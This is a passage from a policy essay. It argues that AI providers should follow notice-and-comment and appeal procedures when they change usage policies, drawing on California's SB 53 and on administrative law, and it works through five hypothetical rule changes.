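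The published version of the article bases its argument partly on the limited competition that the largest platforms face, which is less true of AI assistants. *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021), a paper from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, also calls for due process from dominant platforms, including an impartial decision-maker. But it proposes judging dominance partly by how seriously a platform can harm a user. By that standard, a provider might owe more to a business that depends on its model than to a casual user.

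Enforcement would need care. Credit reports remained full of errors after Congress required credit bureaus to investigate complaints, and Van Loo partly blames weak penalties. Van Loo would let users sue over bad procedures and have a regulator, probably the FTC, inspect samples of platforms' records.

Even a perfect appeals system would not give users a say in the rules. If the appeals body ruled for the Ohio developer, OpenAI could rewrite the rule so that she would lose next time. American constitutional law similarly separates individual decisions from general rules. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that Denver property owners had no right to individual hearings on an order raising the taxable value of all property in the city by 40%, because the order applied to everyone. Justice Holmes reasoned that people's protection against general rules lies in their power over those who make them.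 ChatGPT's users have no such power over OpenAI, so they have a greater need for another way to influence its rules.

### California's duty to explain changes

California already makes large AI developers justify some changes to their safety frameworks. Its 2025 law SB 53 applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the most powerful models. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Developers that break the law risk civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

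In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if safety measures fell behind. The law covers this kind of change, at least where the revised commitment is part of the company's statutory framework. But the company can explain the change afterward, and it doesn't have to take comments or persuade anyone.

SB 53 does not require developers to justify changes to users' terms. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Readers could compare successive reports to see how the restrictions have changed, but a developer can also change its usage policy between releases.

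A legislature could extend the duty to usage policies fairly easily. SB 53 already addresses the risk of informing abusers by letting a developer leave out details to protect public safety. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Such a law might face a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which required social networks to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Requiring developers to publish a marked-up text would probably be legally safer than requiring them to defend each rule about lawful speech.

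### Five changes and the procedure each deserves

Suppose a large AI provider is considering five changes. The periods in the table are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose somewhat longer or shorter ones.

| Change | Public comments | When it applies | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on imitating people's voices, after a wave of fake ransom calls | Afterwards | Immediately | Expires after 90 days unless confirmed |
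| "Exploding drones" added to a list of banned weapons | None | On notice to users | Marked-up text; users can dispute that it is a clarification |
| Ban on all campaign letters | 30 days, on a draft | 60 days after adoption | Old rule or a refund for prepaid time |
| Insurers may reject claims without human review | 30 days, on a draft | On adoption | Groups representing patients and policyholders invited to comment |
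| Training on users' chats | Optional | When each user agrees | No preselected answer; refusing costs nothing |

Suppose criminals are using an AI model to imitate voices and cheat fifty families a day out of $1,000 each. If the provider took comments for thirty days before banning voice imitation, the victims would lose $1.5 million. An immediate ban might also block 200 honest customers, such as a theatre company that imitates a retired actor with his permission. If each lost $500 before the provider corrected the rule, the total would be $100,000. The provider should therefore act first, but give the theatre company a chance to explain its work before the ban becomes permanent.

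A provider can add drones to its list of weapons without consultation if its policy already bans weapons in general, because nobody loses a permitted use. Users still need a way to object, since the provider could be wrong about how they understood the policy. OpenAI's rule against the Ohio developer's scoring would not qualify for this exemption, because the old wording was vague and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the broader reading. OpenAI should have published a draft, as with the campaign letters.

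The ban on campaign letters should go through the fullest procedure, because the letters are lawful political speech and the provider has no special expertise in how far AI should be involved in elections. If the provider discovered that one campaign was sending voters false polling dates, it could ban that deception at once without banning everyone's letters.

Allowing insurers to reject claims automatically could hurt patients and policyholders, most of whom have no contract with the provider. The provider might still see no need to consult anyone, because insurers would welcome the change. Section 553 sensibly lets an agency apply a rule that relaxes restrictions without the usual thirty-day wait, but still requires it to take comments first. Few patients would see the provider's draft, so the provider should consult the groups that represent them.

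A provider that wants to train on users' chats should ask each user instead of deciding through public comments, because each user can choose for herself without affecting what others choose. Even if 5,000 people wrote in to support the plan, they could not consent for a woman who had told the chatbot about her divorce. The provider might use comments to improve its explanation, but it should then require each user to accept or refuse before training begins.

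A provider could avoid these requirements by misclassifying a change, for example by calling the ban on campaign letters an emergency. The provider should therefore state, whenever it announces a change, which procedure it used and why. An independent body like the one Van Loo proposes could check those statements and send a supposedly urgent rule back for comments if the emergency was an excuse.
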